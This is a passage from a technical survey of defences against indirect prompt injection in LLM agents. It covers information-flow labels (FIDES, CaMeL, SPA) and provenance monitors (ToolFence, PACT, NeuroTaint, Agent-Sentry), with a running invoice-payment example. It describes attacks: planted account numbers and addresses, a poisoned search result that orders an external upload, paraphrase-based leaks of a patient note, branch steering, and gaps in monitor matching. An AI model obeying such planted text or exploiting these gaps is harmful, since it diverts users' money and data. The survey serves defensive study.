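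*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) later added labels to such a split. Its f-secure system labels information and keeps anything untrusted out of the planning phase. According to Costa and colleagues, the paper proves a formal security property, but the working version of the system still lets untrusted data influence plans indirectly.

In FIDES the quarantined model is a tool, `query_llm`, which the planner calls with a question and a list of variables. The result's label is the join of the context label and the labels of all the variables. The join has to include the context label because the planner wrote the question, which may contain something the planner read, such as the supplier number in Ana's memo.

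Quarantine stops the second model from calling tools, but hostile text can still control its answer. Costa and colleagues mention an e-mail with instructions to produce an empty summary. A hidden line in Northwind's invoice might likewise make the model report 41,800 euros instead of 4,180.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, reports a more serious version of this problem that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the notes from their last meeting. The privileged model makes a sound plan and has the quarantined model extract the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address, and the assistant then sends the document there.

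The attack succeeded because the attacker supplied an authority-bearing argument, as in the last column of the table above, even though the privileged model worked correctly and the quarantined model never called a tool. The original Dual LLM pattern does not record that the address came from the notes. FIDES records this in the variable's label, but the label only helps if a policy checks it.

### Regenerating an answer from trusted documents

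Variables keep untrusted text away from the planner. Siddiqui and colleagues instead let the model read everything and then test whether it needed the untrusted text. Suppose a user asks for the population of New York City. One search result, from a trusted source, gives 8.4 million, and another, from an untrusted source, gives about 8 million. If the model answers "approximately 8.4 million", the trusted result alone would have been enough, but the basic planner would still label the answer untrusted.

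Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the user's prompt x with the full set of documents C, and keep the answer y.
2. Pick a more permissive label L′, such as "trusted", and remove every document whose label is not at or below it. Call the remaining set C′.
3. Calculate how likely the model would have been to write the same y from C′ alone. Accept L′ if U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C′) ≤ λ, where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. U is the negative of perplexity, so U is higher when the model assigns the answer a higher probability.
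4. Run the model again on C′ and return this new answer with the label L′.

Trying every subset of the documents would take far too long, so the method tries only the labels that those documents can produce. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", it has one alternative to test. In the worst case, where every document has its own label, the number of model calls grows exponentially with the number of documents.

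The fourth step makes the label reliable. The test in the third step is only a heuristic, and hostile text can mislead it. But the model produces the user's answer in a run where it sees nothing above L′, so Siddiqui and colleagues can still guarantee that a mistaken test won't put a trusted label on an answer that drew on untrusted text.

They give up two other guarantees. The new answer may differ from the original or be worse. The search may also miss the most permissive label available. The proof that it finds every such label assumes that extra documents never make the model's answers worse, but real models get distracted. An attacker can plant distracting text to keep the label untrusted and hold up the task.

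The tests used Llama 2, a family of open models from 2023 that is far behind current ones. A better label was possible in 20 of 40 hand-written conversations between a user and a tool-using agent, and the method found it in 17 of those 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. On questions about pairs of news articles where a better label was possible, the method improved the label 57 percent of the time with the smaller model and only 39 percent with the larger. The conversations are few and simple, so the news results are probably a better guide to how the method handles messy material.

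Siddiqui and colleagues also asked the models directly which documents they had used. With two labels and short conversations, the larger model improved 80 percent of the labels. But with 14 documents that each had a separate label, it identified the right combinations in 13 percent of cases, compared with 86 percent for the search. This is further evidence against letting a model report its own sources.

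For Ana's payment, the method would fail if an application ran it on the complete tool call. The amount, 4,180 euros, appears only in the invoice, so the model can't produce the same call from trusted documents. The method could work for the account number alone, since Ana's request and the vendor record are enough to determine 7731. As Siddiqui and colleagues note, an application that knows the required label beforehand can skip the search and give the model only suitable documents. A payments agent could always generate the account number this way.

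Other researchers have looked for ways to measure influence with less computation. *RTBAS* (2025) uses a language model as a judge, or the model's attention patterns, to decide which labels are relevant, and redacts the data it classifies as unused. Like the second run in Siddiqui's method, the redaction prevents the model from using data whose label the system has dropped.

*GIF* (2026) departs further from the all-or-nothing rule. It slightly perturbs the model's internal representation of a passage and measures how much the output probabilities change. If they hardly change, little information is flowing from that passage, and a policy might ignore the passage. This could suit a long summary with many sources. It looks riskier for an account number, because one bit of information is enough to choose between 7731 and 0092.

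### Tasks whose next step depends on the data

How much an agent can do with hidden variables depends on the task. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final response would solve it whatever the stored data turned out to be. Let S(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the stored data is d. The task is data-independent if some sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d:

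S(d₁) ∩ S(d₂) ∩ … ≠ ∅

Forwarding the top three e-mails to a colleague is data-independent, since the agent reads the mailbox and passes the contents on by name. The task stays data-independent if the quarantined model summarizes the e-mails first. Ana's payment can work the same way, with steps to look up the supplier, read the invoice, extract the amount and pay.

In a data-dependent task, the right steps depend on the data. If Ana asks the agent to "deal with whatever Northwind has sent", the right response might be a payment, a complaint or nothing. Someone has to read the e-mail before choosing a response, and if the planner reads it, the e-mail taints the planner's context.

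Costa and colleagues manually classified the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four working environments, including the messaging service Slack. The middle two columns below both cover data-independent tasks.

| Environment | Passing data on is enough | Needs a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
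| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

Some data-dependent tasks need only a small piece of information. In one example from the FIDES paper, the agent must check three e-mails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planner has `query_llm` answer yes or no, inspects that answer, and then has `query_llm` extract the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. Because the planner has now read one untrusted word, a strict policy would refuse the calendar event. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser policy, on the grounds that a bare yes or no is unlikely to contain an injection.

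*SPA* (2026), which checks a whole plan before running it, is stricter. A step that runs only when some condition holds inherits the condition's label as well as the labels of its inputs. An untrusted yes-or-no answer would therefore taint the calendar event, and the verifier would reject the event if the calendar required trusted data.

Sometimes the planner can learn what it needs without opening any variable. In one Slack task, the user wants to add Alice to the channel with the fewest messages. FIDES hides the channel names and message text, but the model can still see how many items are in each list. It finds an empty list and adds Alice to that channel by its variable name. Anyone who could post messages could have changed the outcome, and the labels would not show it. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies, a property called explicit secrecy, but not what someone can infer from the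 agent's choice of steps.

In one banking task, the agent was told to change the user's password if it noticed a suspicious transaction. The transaction amounts and dates were trusted, while the descriptions were hidden in variables. The model decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password without opening any description. No policy blocked the change, because the model had read only trusted data, but the descriptions might have shown that the payment was harmless.

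In other banking tasks, the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, for example to schedule a transfer. The file is untrusted, so reading it taints the context and the policy blocks the transfer. Costa and colleagues count most such failures as intended behaviour. The user did want the agent to follow the file, but an attacker who could edit it could choose the payment.

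## Planning before reading: interpreters that label every value

In FIDES, the planner chooses one action at a time and can open a hidden variable before choosing the next. CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, removes that option. A model writes the whole task as a short program, using only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and ordinary software then runs it. When a later step reads Northwind's invoice, its text can't add a tool call to the program.

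### The parts of CaMeL

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, describe how its parts fit together:

- **Privileged planner:** this model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see what the tools return.
- **Quarantined reader:** this model has no tools. The program calls it like a function to extract a value, such as an e-mail address, from a piece of text.
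- **Interpreter:** this software runs the program, makes the tool calls and attaches a capability to every value.
- **Policies:** before a tool call, the interpreter runs a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their capabilities. The function returns "allowed" or "denied", with a reason.

A capability in CaMeL is a label on a value, unlike Hardy's tokens of authority. Its two fields, Sources and Readers, record where the value came from and who may read it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agents, writes the label as Sources × Readers. Labels combine as they do in FIDES, with named sources in place of writers.

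Some capabilities depend on what a tool returns. As Nikolaou and colleagues explain, the description of a calendar event may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if somebody else did, so the interpreter can't label the description until it has fetched the event. The policies can be very short. The one for changing a password denies the call if the new password isn't trusted, because it "does not come from the user".

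### Ana's payment as a program

Suppose Ana asks the agent to pay Northwind's October invoice and to put the invoice number and the supplier number in the memo. The planner could write:

```
1  record  = get_vendor("Northwind")
2  invoice = get_invoice_email("Northwind", "October")
3  amount  = query_ai_assistant(f"Total in euros: {invoice}", float)
4  number  = query_ai_assistant(f"Invoice number: {invoice}", str)
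5  memo    = f"Invoice {number}, supplier no. {record.supplier_no}"
6  pay_invoice("Northwind", record.account, amount, memo)
```

As the interpreter works through the lines, it records these capabilities:

| Line | Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `record`, with account 7731 | request, vendor record | Ana, Ben |
| 2 | `invoice`, with account 0092 | request, e-mail | Ana, sender |
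| 3 | `amount`, 4,180 euros | request, e-mail | Ana, sender |
| 4 | `number`, 1047 | request, e-mail | Ana, sender |
| 5 | `memo` | request, vendor record, e-mail | Ana |

The request appears in every row because Ana's words supplied the search terms and the questions. At line 6 the interpreter passes the four arguments and their capabilities to the policy for `pay_invoice`. Modelled on the password policy, it could be:

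```
if is_trusted(args["account"]):
    return Allowed()
return Denied("The account is not from Ana or the vendor record.")
```

If the company treats Ana's request and the vendor record as trusted, the payment to 7731 goes through. The planner wrote `record.account` instead of the digits before any component opened the invoice, so the invoice can't substitute another account.

A careless plan might have used the quarantined reader to extract the account from the invoice. That value would have the sources "request, e-mail", and the policy would refuse it even if the invoice showed the right account.

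The invoice still determines the amount, so this policy would allow an inflated figure under the company's 5,000-euro limit. Ana is still the memo's only reader, so the earlier difficulty remains.

### The critique in "Operationalizing CaMeL"

In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) discuss what a company would have to change before relying on the system. They object to Python because it determines types only at run time, lets errors redirect the program, and supports reflection, which allows code to inspect and alter itself. These features make it harder to predict where information will flow. For example, an error that occurs only when a secret has a certain value reveals one bit of the secret each time.

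One proposal is a purpose-built language with bounded loops, simple conditionals and no reflection. Functions could not take other functions as arguments, and labels would be part of each value's type. A proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs) could then confirm that secret inputs never affect public outputs except through approved channels.

CaMeL already has some of these restrictions. Its interpreter rejects arbitrary `while` loops, and *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL programs can't define their own functions. The programs that remain are regular enough for Nikolaou and colleagues to translate each one into a finite-state model and check it against rules before any tool runs. They could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark this way. The other six depend on facts at run time, such as who can read a file.

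A flaw that *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) attributes to Garby and colleagues gives the critique better support. A variable can keep a trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined its value, particularly if the program would have changed the variable on a branch it didn't take.

A narrower language can also make agents less useful. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of Baya, an agent that writes its program before visiting a website. The earlier version wrote plans in JSON, with fixed operations for filtering, looping and branching, and the later one wrote Python. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the planner, the switch to Python raised the average success rate across four sites from 66.9 to 82.4 percent. The web tasks needed more than the JSON format offered, though that format isn't the typed language that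 Tallam and Miller want.

Writing the policies is harder to avoid. Each tool in CaMeL has its own policy function, and Tallam and Miller expect a company with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules that nobody audits centrally. They recommend a declarative language such as Rego, which Open Policy Agent uses, with shared modules for common rules. That would make the rules easier to review, but somebody would still have to decide which sources to require for each tool's arguments. A forgotten check on `account` would leave Ana's payment unprotected.

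Tallam and Miller also want lighter checks for less dangerous actions. Reading public data would need only a basic provenance check, changes to the user's own files would need confirmation if an argument is untrusted, and bank transfers would keep the full checks and add multi-factor approval. They describe CaMeL as refusing every call with an untrusted argument by default, but the password policy tests one named argument, so CaMeL's rules can be more selective.

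Two smaller proposals address the assumption that the user's message is safe. One would screen the message for suspicious links and phrases. The other would label text from uploaded files separately, which would help if Ana attached the invoice to her request. The paper estimates that a task in which the quarantined reader handles ten e-mails could take over ten seconds. It reports that reusing earlier plans and parsing structured data with ordinary code cut this time by up to half in internal tests, but it gives no details of those tests.

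### SPA's check on the whole plan

*SPA* uses a small plan language much like the one Tallam and Miller ask for. A plan is a JSON list of steps. Each step retrieves a stored result, calls a tool, queries a quarantined model, displays something to the user, tests a condition or loops over a list. Arguments can't contain arithmetic or function calls, so every dependency is explicit in the plan, and a verifier can label the entire plan before any tool runs.

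For a step s that uses the values x₁ to xₙ, the verifier computes the label

λ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

SPA ranks trusted data above untrusted data, so the formula here uses the FIDES order instead. The term pc ("program counter") is the label of the control context, which is whatever caused the step to run. It starts as the label of the user's request. Inside a conditional branch, the verifier joins pc with the labels of the values tested, and inside a loop, with the label of the list being looped over. A payment that depends on the contents of an untrusted e-mail is therefore untrusted even if all its arguments are trusted.

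The verifier then compares λ(s) with the single requirement the deployer set for the tool. Because λ(s) is a join, one insufficiently trusted argument makes SPA reject the call and the whole plan with it. If `pay_invoice` required trusted data, SPA would reject Ana's program because the amount comes from an e-mail. If the company relaxed the requirement to allow the amount, SPA would also accept the account ending 0092.

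SPA is less strict about failures in the final display. The verifier checks each item in the message to the user against a separate policy, replaces any item that fails with a redaction marker and leaves the rest. This is acceptable because showing text to the user doesn't trigger any outside action.

SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Suppose Ana asks the agent on Monday to find the invoice and remember its details, and on Tuesday to pay "the invoice from yesterday". On Monday the system stores the details as a value, its label, and a description of what the value is and which request produced it. On Tuesday the planner receives only the description, which consists of the data format and notes that Monday's planner wrote before any tool ran. The plan can then include a step to retrieve the value, which comes back with Monday's label. The account number is therefore still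 untrusted, even though no tool has read an e-mail on Tuesday.

SPA's planner gets one attempt per request and isn't told why a plan failed, so neither hostile text nor an attacker's tool can use the error to shape a second plan. CaMeL does retry, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports another finding by Garby and colleagues that repeated failures can leak information when they depend on the policy.

### Results on single and successive requests

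*SPA* tests its system on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both planner and quarantined model. Each configuration had 949 runs with an injected attack, written by someone who knew the sequence of tools needed for the attacker's goal. A second benchmark, AgentDojo-MQ, splits each of these tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later requests need results from earlier ones.

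The tests also compared runs with and without the label checks, and a planner that is given the real tools with one that isn't. The second planner works with tools that a model invents from the request, and another stage matches them to real ones. This keeps hostile tool descriptions away from the planner.

| Planner | Label checks | Tasks completed, single request | Attacks succeeding, single request | Tasks completed, successive requests | Attacks succeeding, successive requests |
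|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the real tools | off | 53.0% | 0.4% | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Sees the real tools | on | 29.0% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Uses invented tools | off | 14.1% | 0.0% | 12.6% | 0.0% |
| Uses invented tools | on | 6.7% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 0.0% |

The completion rates are for runs without an attack. On single requests, the label checks stopped four attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, all on the same banking task, and lowered the completion rate by 24 percentage points. About 53 percent of runs with the checks on ended in a rejection, typically because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required more trusted input. Runs with invented tools did worse mainly because about three-quarters of them failed at the matching stage.

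Planning first had already stopped nearly all of these attacks, so the test is little evidence of what the labels add. The labels are meant to catch a planted value inside a correct plan, like the account ending 0092, but AgentDojo's attacks mostly try to inject new instructions. The test of successive requests has the same weakness. Attacks succeeded in only 0.6 percent of runs even in a further configuration that had no label checks and let the planner see the stored values themselves. SPA's paper acknowledges that the benchmark is a weak test of delayed attacks.

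The results on memory are better. When a request needed something that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved the item 95.4 percent of the time without label checks and 89.9 percent with them. The planner could evidently find the right item from its description alone. To recover some of the work lost to label checks, the paper suggests labeling fields separately, setting separate requirements for arguments, and allowing endorsement after an explicit check.

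### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

A program written in advance can't contain steps that nobody could foresee. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that must run tests and fix the ones that fail. The right patch depends on the error log, and each patch changes the next log.

Tasks that need a new plan after reading may be fewer than they seem. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, that found none, assuming complete tools for each site. Costa and colleagues had classified over 40 percent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent, but their definition is broader. It includes tasks that call for one of two known actions, which a planner can write into the program as branches. But real requests are vaguer than benchmark tasks, as Chow and colleagues acknowledge, and a planner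 still could not write a program in advance for "Deal with whatever Northwind has sent."

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has no access to the screen, so it tries to write enough branches for every likely situation, including pop-ups, login pages and failed clicks. Its programs average about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps never run. The system kept at most 57 percent of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

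More branches give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. For instance, a fake cookie notice can lead it down a branch where it clicks on an advertisement. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes fixing in advance which parameters and destinations each branch may use. On the paper's own benchmark, this cut the attack success rate from 89.5 percent to zero and kept 97 percent of utility. In Ana's case, the branch that pays Northwind could be limited to the account in the vendor record.

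Baya, the agent from Chow and colleagues, allows up to three new plans but limits the information its planner receives about a failure. The planner can receive the fact that a request lacked a quantity, for example, but not the text of a page. This works only if error messages never repeat content from the website, which Chow and colleagues assume.

Baya completed 77.8 percent of 581 WebArena tasks across three models, compared with 66.7 percent for an agent with the same tools that chose each step as it went. Baya took 327 seconds per task, compared with 87 for the other agent, and cost about twice as much. In a separate security test, no injection influenced Baya's actions. However, Chow and colleagues had built the website tools by hand, and Baya doesn't track the provenance of arguments, so it wouldn't detect a planted account number.

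*Kaer* (2026) applies a similar restriction to groups of agents that may be hostile to one another. An agent can report a failure only by choosing from a list of conditions fixed before deployment, and the system rechecks each repaired plan against its policies. This lets a planner react to the listed failures, but a coding agent wouldn't learn from it which error in the log to fix. For requirements that emerge only during a run, Chow and colleagues suggest returning to the user, who can read the new information and make a fresh request.

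## Reconstructing where an argument came from

FIDES, CaMeL and SPA attach labels while the agent runs, so a company has to design its agent to use them. Ordinary agents keep no labels, but a monitor can take each argument of a finished tool call and search the log of the run for its likely source. In Ana's case, the log contains her request, the vendor record and the invoice. The monitor infers the source, so it can be wrong even if the log is complete.

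### Searching for the value

The simplest method is to search for an exact copy. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a monitor that gives each argument one of three tags. The tag is "user" if the value occurs word for word in the user's request, "tool" plus the tool's name if it occurs in the output of a tool that has already run, and "model" if it occurs in neither. The monitor works out the tags itself and doesn't ask the agent. Ana's payment would get these:

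| Argument | Value in the call | Where the monitor finds it | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Northwind | Ana's request | user |
| Account | ending 7731 | vendor record | tool: vendor lookup |
| Account in the other payment | ending 0092 | invoice | tool: e-mail |
| Amount | 4180 | nowhere, if the invoice has "4.180,00" | model |
| Memo | Invoice 1047, supplier no. 2231 | nowhere as a whole | model |

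The tags distinguish the two accounts without any change to the agent. The last two rows are less useful because "model" covers both values the agent reformatted and values it made up. The amount came from the invoice, but the agent dropped the punctuation, and the memo combines numbers from two documents.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser matcher. It looks for exact copies of the argument and for the argument inside longer text, extracts identifiers with a known format, such as e-mail addresses and international bank account numbers, and accepts near matches. Near matches help with names that people write in different ways, but they would be a poor test for an account number, because a planted number might differ from the real one in only a few digits.

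A match shows only that the same characters appeared earlier. "Northwind" probably appears in all three documents. Tools also tend to repeat search terms in their output. If the agent searched the vendor system for the account ending 0092 and got "no supplier has account 0092", those digits would appear in the output of a trusted tool. A matcher that preferred the most trusted source would then accept them. Preferring the least trusted source avoids this, but an outsider could then taint Ana's correct account just by printing it on the invoice.

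### Changed values and the cautious label

PACT, the monitor that Fan and colleagues built to check each argument separately, tries three methods in turn:

1. **Exact matching** compares the argument with the structured values in the record.
2. **Heuristics** use the argument's role to recognize transformations that PACT can identify with high confidence.
3. **A language model** classifies the arguments that remain ambiguous.

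PACT uses the more cautious label if the result is uncertain or the argument is authority-bearing. It also treats the output of tools that read web pages, files or messages as external content, unless there is a trusted statement to the contrary about the tool.

PACT also has to infer the arguments' roles. It applies fixed rules to the tool's name, argument names, types and descriptions. For example, it classifies recipients, accounts and file paths as targets, and summaries and message bodies as content. Names can be misleading. An argument called `query` might contain harmless search words in one tool and a database command in another, so PACT treats it strictly unless the description makes its function clear.

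On 20 real MCP tools, the pipeline assigned the right role 87.1 percent of the time and the right provenance 77.4 percent. If the provenance rate applied to each argument and the errors were independent, PACT would assign the right provenance to all four arguments of a four-argument payment in only about 36 percent of calls (0.774⁴).

The two kinds of provenance error have different consequences, but an overall accuracy figure counts them equally. Labelling 7731 as external would block a legitimate payment, while labelling 0092 as vendor data could send money to an attacker. The cautious fallback makes the first error more likely to avoid the second.

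In tests on AgentDojo, mistakes about roles caused legitimate calls to fail, and mistakes about provenance mainly affected runs that read a web page and then sent an e-mail. Fan and colleagues name "output-trust over-labeling" as the most important remaining failure, which seems to mean that a tool's output is initially labeled as more trustworthy than it is. Better matching wouldn't fix that, because the monitor would find the correct source but copy the wrong label from it.

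The monitor must also trace arguments back beyond the last tool. In a controlled test, Fan and colleagues removed PACT's record of origins from earlier steps. Normal tasks still succeeded, but the share of attacks blocked fell from 100 to 80 percent because untrusted content could pass through an intermediate tool and lose the record of its origin.

### Paraphrase, translation and delayed reuse

String matching works when an agent copies a value, but agents often rewrite values instead. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program that audits the logs of finished runs, and gives three cases that are hard for simpler methods.

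In one example, a research agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to include a polished paraphrase of a confidential patient note in its final memo. The memo reveals the patient's cancer diagnosis and treatment but contains no sentence from the note. Translation also makes the source hard to trace, since it replaces nearly every word but keeps the meaning.

In the second case, a poisoned search result includes a claim that a compliance rule requires the agent to upload all its results to an outside address before doing anything else. The agent then calls an upload tool instead of running code as it normally would. The uploaded text is the agent's own research, so comparing it with the poisoned result does not reveal the attack. But in Cai and colleagues' example, the attacker's web address appears word for word in both the search result and the call. A matcher that checked the address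 would therefore catch the attack, although they present it as one that leaves no trace in the call's data.

In the third case, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast of $84.6 million in memory, and three days later another session retrieves it and puts it in a report. The new session's log starts with the memory lookup and doesn't include the original document, so a matcher would find the unchanged figure but trace it only to the agent's memory.

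NeuroTaint deals with the memory problem by saving labels next to the stored content and restoring them when the agent retrieves it. This goes beyond reconstruction, because something has to record the labels when the agent writes to memory. SPA takes a similar approach with the values it keeps between requests.

For rewritten text, NeuroTaint tries four comparisons, starting with the cheapest:

- **A marker.** The software adds a unique random string to the text that a tool returns and looks for it in later calls.
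- **Shared characters.** It finds the longest sequence of characters that the source and the argument have in common, and divides its length by the length of the shorter text.
- **Similar meaning.** A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the software measures how close the two lists are.
- **Similar meaning in parts.** The software splits a long source into groups of sentences and compares each group with the argument, so that one hostile paragraph doesn't disappear in a long page.

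The marker gives almost no false alarms, but it works only if the software added it before the agent read the text. It also disappears if the agent rewrites everything.

The other comparisons suit the patient memo better than an account number. Cai and colleagues define the second one so that the shared characters must be in the same order but don't have to be adjacent. A long invoice that contains 7, 7, 3 and 1 in that order, even pages apart, would be a perfect match for "7731". Embeddings may fail to distinguish one account number from another, because "Pay the account ending 7731" and "pay the account ending 0092" mean nearly the same thing and their embeddings are probably very close. Exact matching is still the better starting point for account numbers.

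### Testing what happens without the source

If all four comparisons fail, NeuroTaint tests whether the source affected the agent's decision. It replaces the suspect text in the run's history with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and prompts a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the same call with the same arguments. If the answer is no, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

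Siddiqui and colleagues also removed sources, but they reran the model and used its new answer. NeuroTaint's judge only predicts what the agent would have done. It also outputs a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues warn against treating as a calibrated probability.

Like Siddiqui's method, the test would have to cover Ana's account number alone, because the amount appears only in the invoice. Without the invoice, the agent would have no source for 0092.

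Because NeuroTaint removes one source at a time, it can also miss the influence of sources that make the same claim. Suppose an attacker sends two e-mails that each claim the company must forward all its mail to an outside archive. If NeuroTaint removes either one, the other is still enough to cause the forwarding, so the judge could correctly answer both times that the agent would still forward the mail. Removing both together would reveal the influence, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of documents.

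Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios that they wrote for 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted content was meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint had a recall of 0.935 and a precision of 0.921, which works out to 187 of the 200 influenced calls found and about 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for a FIDES-based baseline.

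That comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage. The baseline treats any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as strong evidence of influence, so it flags ordinary research runs in which nothing harmful flowed. FIDES is designed to be cautious when it can't rule out influence, so a false alarm in this benchmark may be correct by FIDES's standard. The baseline also loses its labels between sessions, although FIDES's formal model keeps labels on stored data. The benchmark's scenario labels reflect what each scenario was designed to do, which may differ from what the agent did in a given run.

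The audit adds about a quarter of a second per unit of execution. Because it runs afterwards, it can't stop a payment, but it could help Ana's company trace one to the e-mail that caused it, or find flows that its rules should have covered.

### A fixed rule and a judging model

ToolFence uses provenance while the agent is running. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes a "blueprint" of permitted calls. For each sensitive argument, the blueprint names the source its value must come from. Ana's blueprint might require the account to come from the vendor record and the amount from the invoice. Ordinary software then checks whether the blueprint permits each call, taking into account how many times the agent has already used that permission.

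The blueprint can't cover every call in advance, so the monitor may use a judging model to add a new kind of call. The model receives Ana's request, the tool, its effect and the required source of each argument, but not the values. It might approve "a payment whose account comes from the vendor record" without receiving the value 7731. Withholding the values protects the model from hostile text in the arguments, and the software still checks the digits in every later call.

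If the judge refuses, a second judge can consider the individual call. It receives the tags and the actual arguments, sometimes with an excerpt of up to 400 characters from the source. It is told to accept a value from a tool only if the user asked the agent to get that kind of value from that source. The excerpt might help it recognize a legitimate account number, but it also shows the attacker's words to a model that decides whether to allow the call.

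Li and colleagues compared several versions on AgentDojo with Alibaba's Qwen3-max. The version in the first row below has no blueprint and sends every call to a judge. The version in the second row uses only the fixed rule.

| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks succeeding | Judge calls per task | Running time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge for every call | 31.20% | 4.35% | 6.35 | 3.20× |
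| Blueprint and fixed check | 25.60% | 0.45% | 0 | 1.45× |
| Judge can extend the blueprint | 30.40% | 0.18% | 1.84 | 2.78× |
| Approvals reused in later sessions | 31.80% | 0.18% | 1.05 | 1.96× |
| Full system | 32.45% | 0.20% | 0.82 | 1.90× |

The judge let through almost ten times as many attacks as the fixed rule but completed more tasks. Combining the two recovered the lost tasks without letting more attacks through. The experiment doesn't show how much the tags contributed, because the first version also lacked a list of permitted tools.

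The full system also approves a read automatically if all its arguments come from the user's request. Approving every read would be unsafe because some attacks only need the agent to open the attacker's web address. In a pilot by Li and colleagues, such attacks succeeded 60 percent of the time in AgentDojo's Slack tasks when ToolFence approved all reads.

The main experiment is more relevant to Ana than most tests on AgentDojo because Li and colleagues separated the 85 attacks that use the same tools as the user's task but change a sensitive argument from the 524 that need another tool. With Qwen3-max, attacks on arguments succeeded 28.1 percent of the time without a defence, 9.2 percent with a filter that only hid irrelevant tools, and 0.8 percent with ToolFence. With GPT-4o, ToolFence reduced the rate from 45.5 to 2.1 percent. Users' ordinary tasks were completed less often with ToolFence,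 falling from 42.7 to 38.9 percent with Qwen3-max and from 84.2 to 82.7 percent with GPT-4o.

None of the six attack templates in that experiment targeted the matching itself. Longer attacks were also harder to stop. In further tests with GPT-4.1-mini, the hostile text was spread over several records, and the agent reached the harmful step only after a series of legitimate lookups. ToolFence reduced the success rate of these attacks from 78.4 to 20.1 percent.

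### Where the right source isn't enough

Even a correct tag won't stop an attack if the rule allows values from a source the attacker can edit. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the blueprint allows the recipient to come from that file. An attacker who can edit the file can then choose the recipient and still satisfy the rule. Ana's request to "pay the October invoice" has the same ambiguity. The model that writes the blueprint might reasonably allow the account to come from the invoice, and 0092 would then pass.

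Reusing approvals makes this harder to control. ToolFence stores the approved kind of call but not the request that justified it. Suppose a colleague of Ana's once told the agent to use the account printed on a supplier's invoice. The stored approval, "account from an invoice e-mail", could later apply to Ana's payment. Li and colleagues consider this safe because the monitor checks that each value occurs in the named tool's output in the current session. But that check would only confirm that 0092 came from an e-mail. Attacks didn't succeed more often when they turned reuse on, though their test wasn't designed to exploit reuse.

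Li and colleagues write that the monitor refuses a call with a sensitive argument tagged "model" before any judge sees it. But in the pseudocode of their first version, the call goes on to the second judge, which has instructions for handling that tag. A company that wanted a firm rule would have to remove that step.

In one failure, every tag was correct. An AI travel agent was choosing a restaurant from a list the user had authorized it to read, and hostile text influenced its choice. All four tool calls passed because the restaurant names did come from the list.

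### Learning normal patterns from earlier runs

Agent-Sentry derives its rules from earlier runs instead of from the current request. For each tool that changes something, it records which lookups came first and whether the arguments came from the user or from an earlier tool's result. It ignores the arguments' values. It allows patterns that have occurred only in normal runs and blocks those that have occurred only in attacks. A judging model decides the rest. It receives the user's request, the earlier steps and the proposed action, but none of the content that the agent retrieved.

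The pattern would distinguish Ana's two payments only if it named the tool that supplied the account. If it recorded only "from an earlier lookup", the payments would look identical, because the agent consults both the vendor record and the invoice each time.

Sequeira and colleagues assembled 6,733 runs, of which 1,455 were normal and the rest attacks, and varied the share from which the system could learn:

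| Runs used for learning | Normal runs allowed | Attacks not blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79.6% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 92.1% | 8.9% |
| 100% | 94.6% | 9.5% |

Each test of Agent-Sentry used all the runs, including those the system had learned from. None of the runs in the last row were therefore new to the system, and only a tenth of those in the second row were. If the familiar normal runs passed at the rate in the last row, the other two rows imply that Agent-Sentry allowed only about 65 to 70 percent of the unfamiliar normal runs. A company whose staff often make unusual requests can expect results closer to that range.

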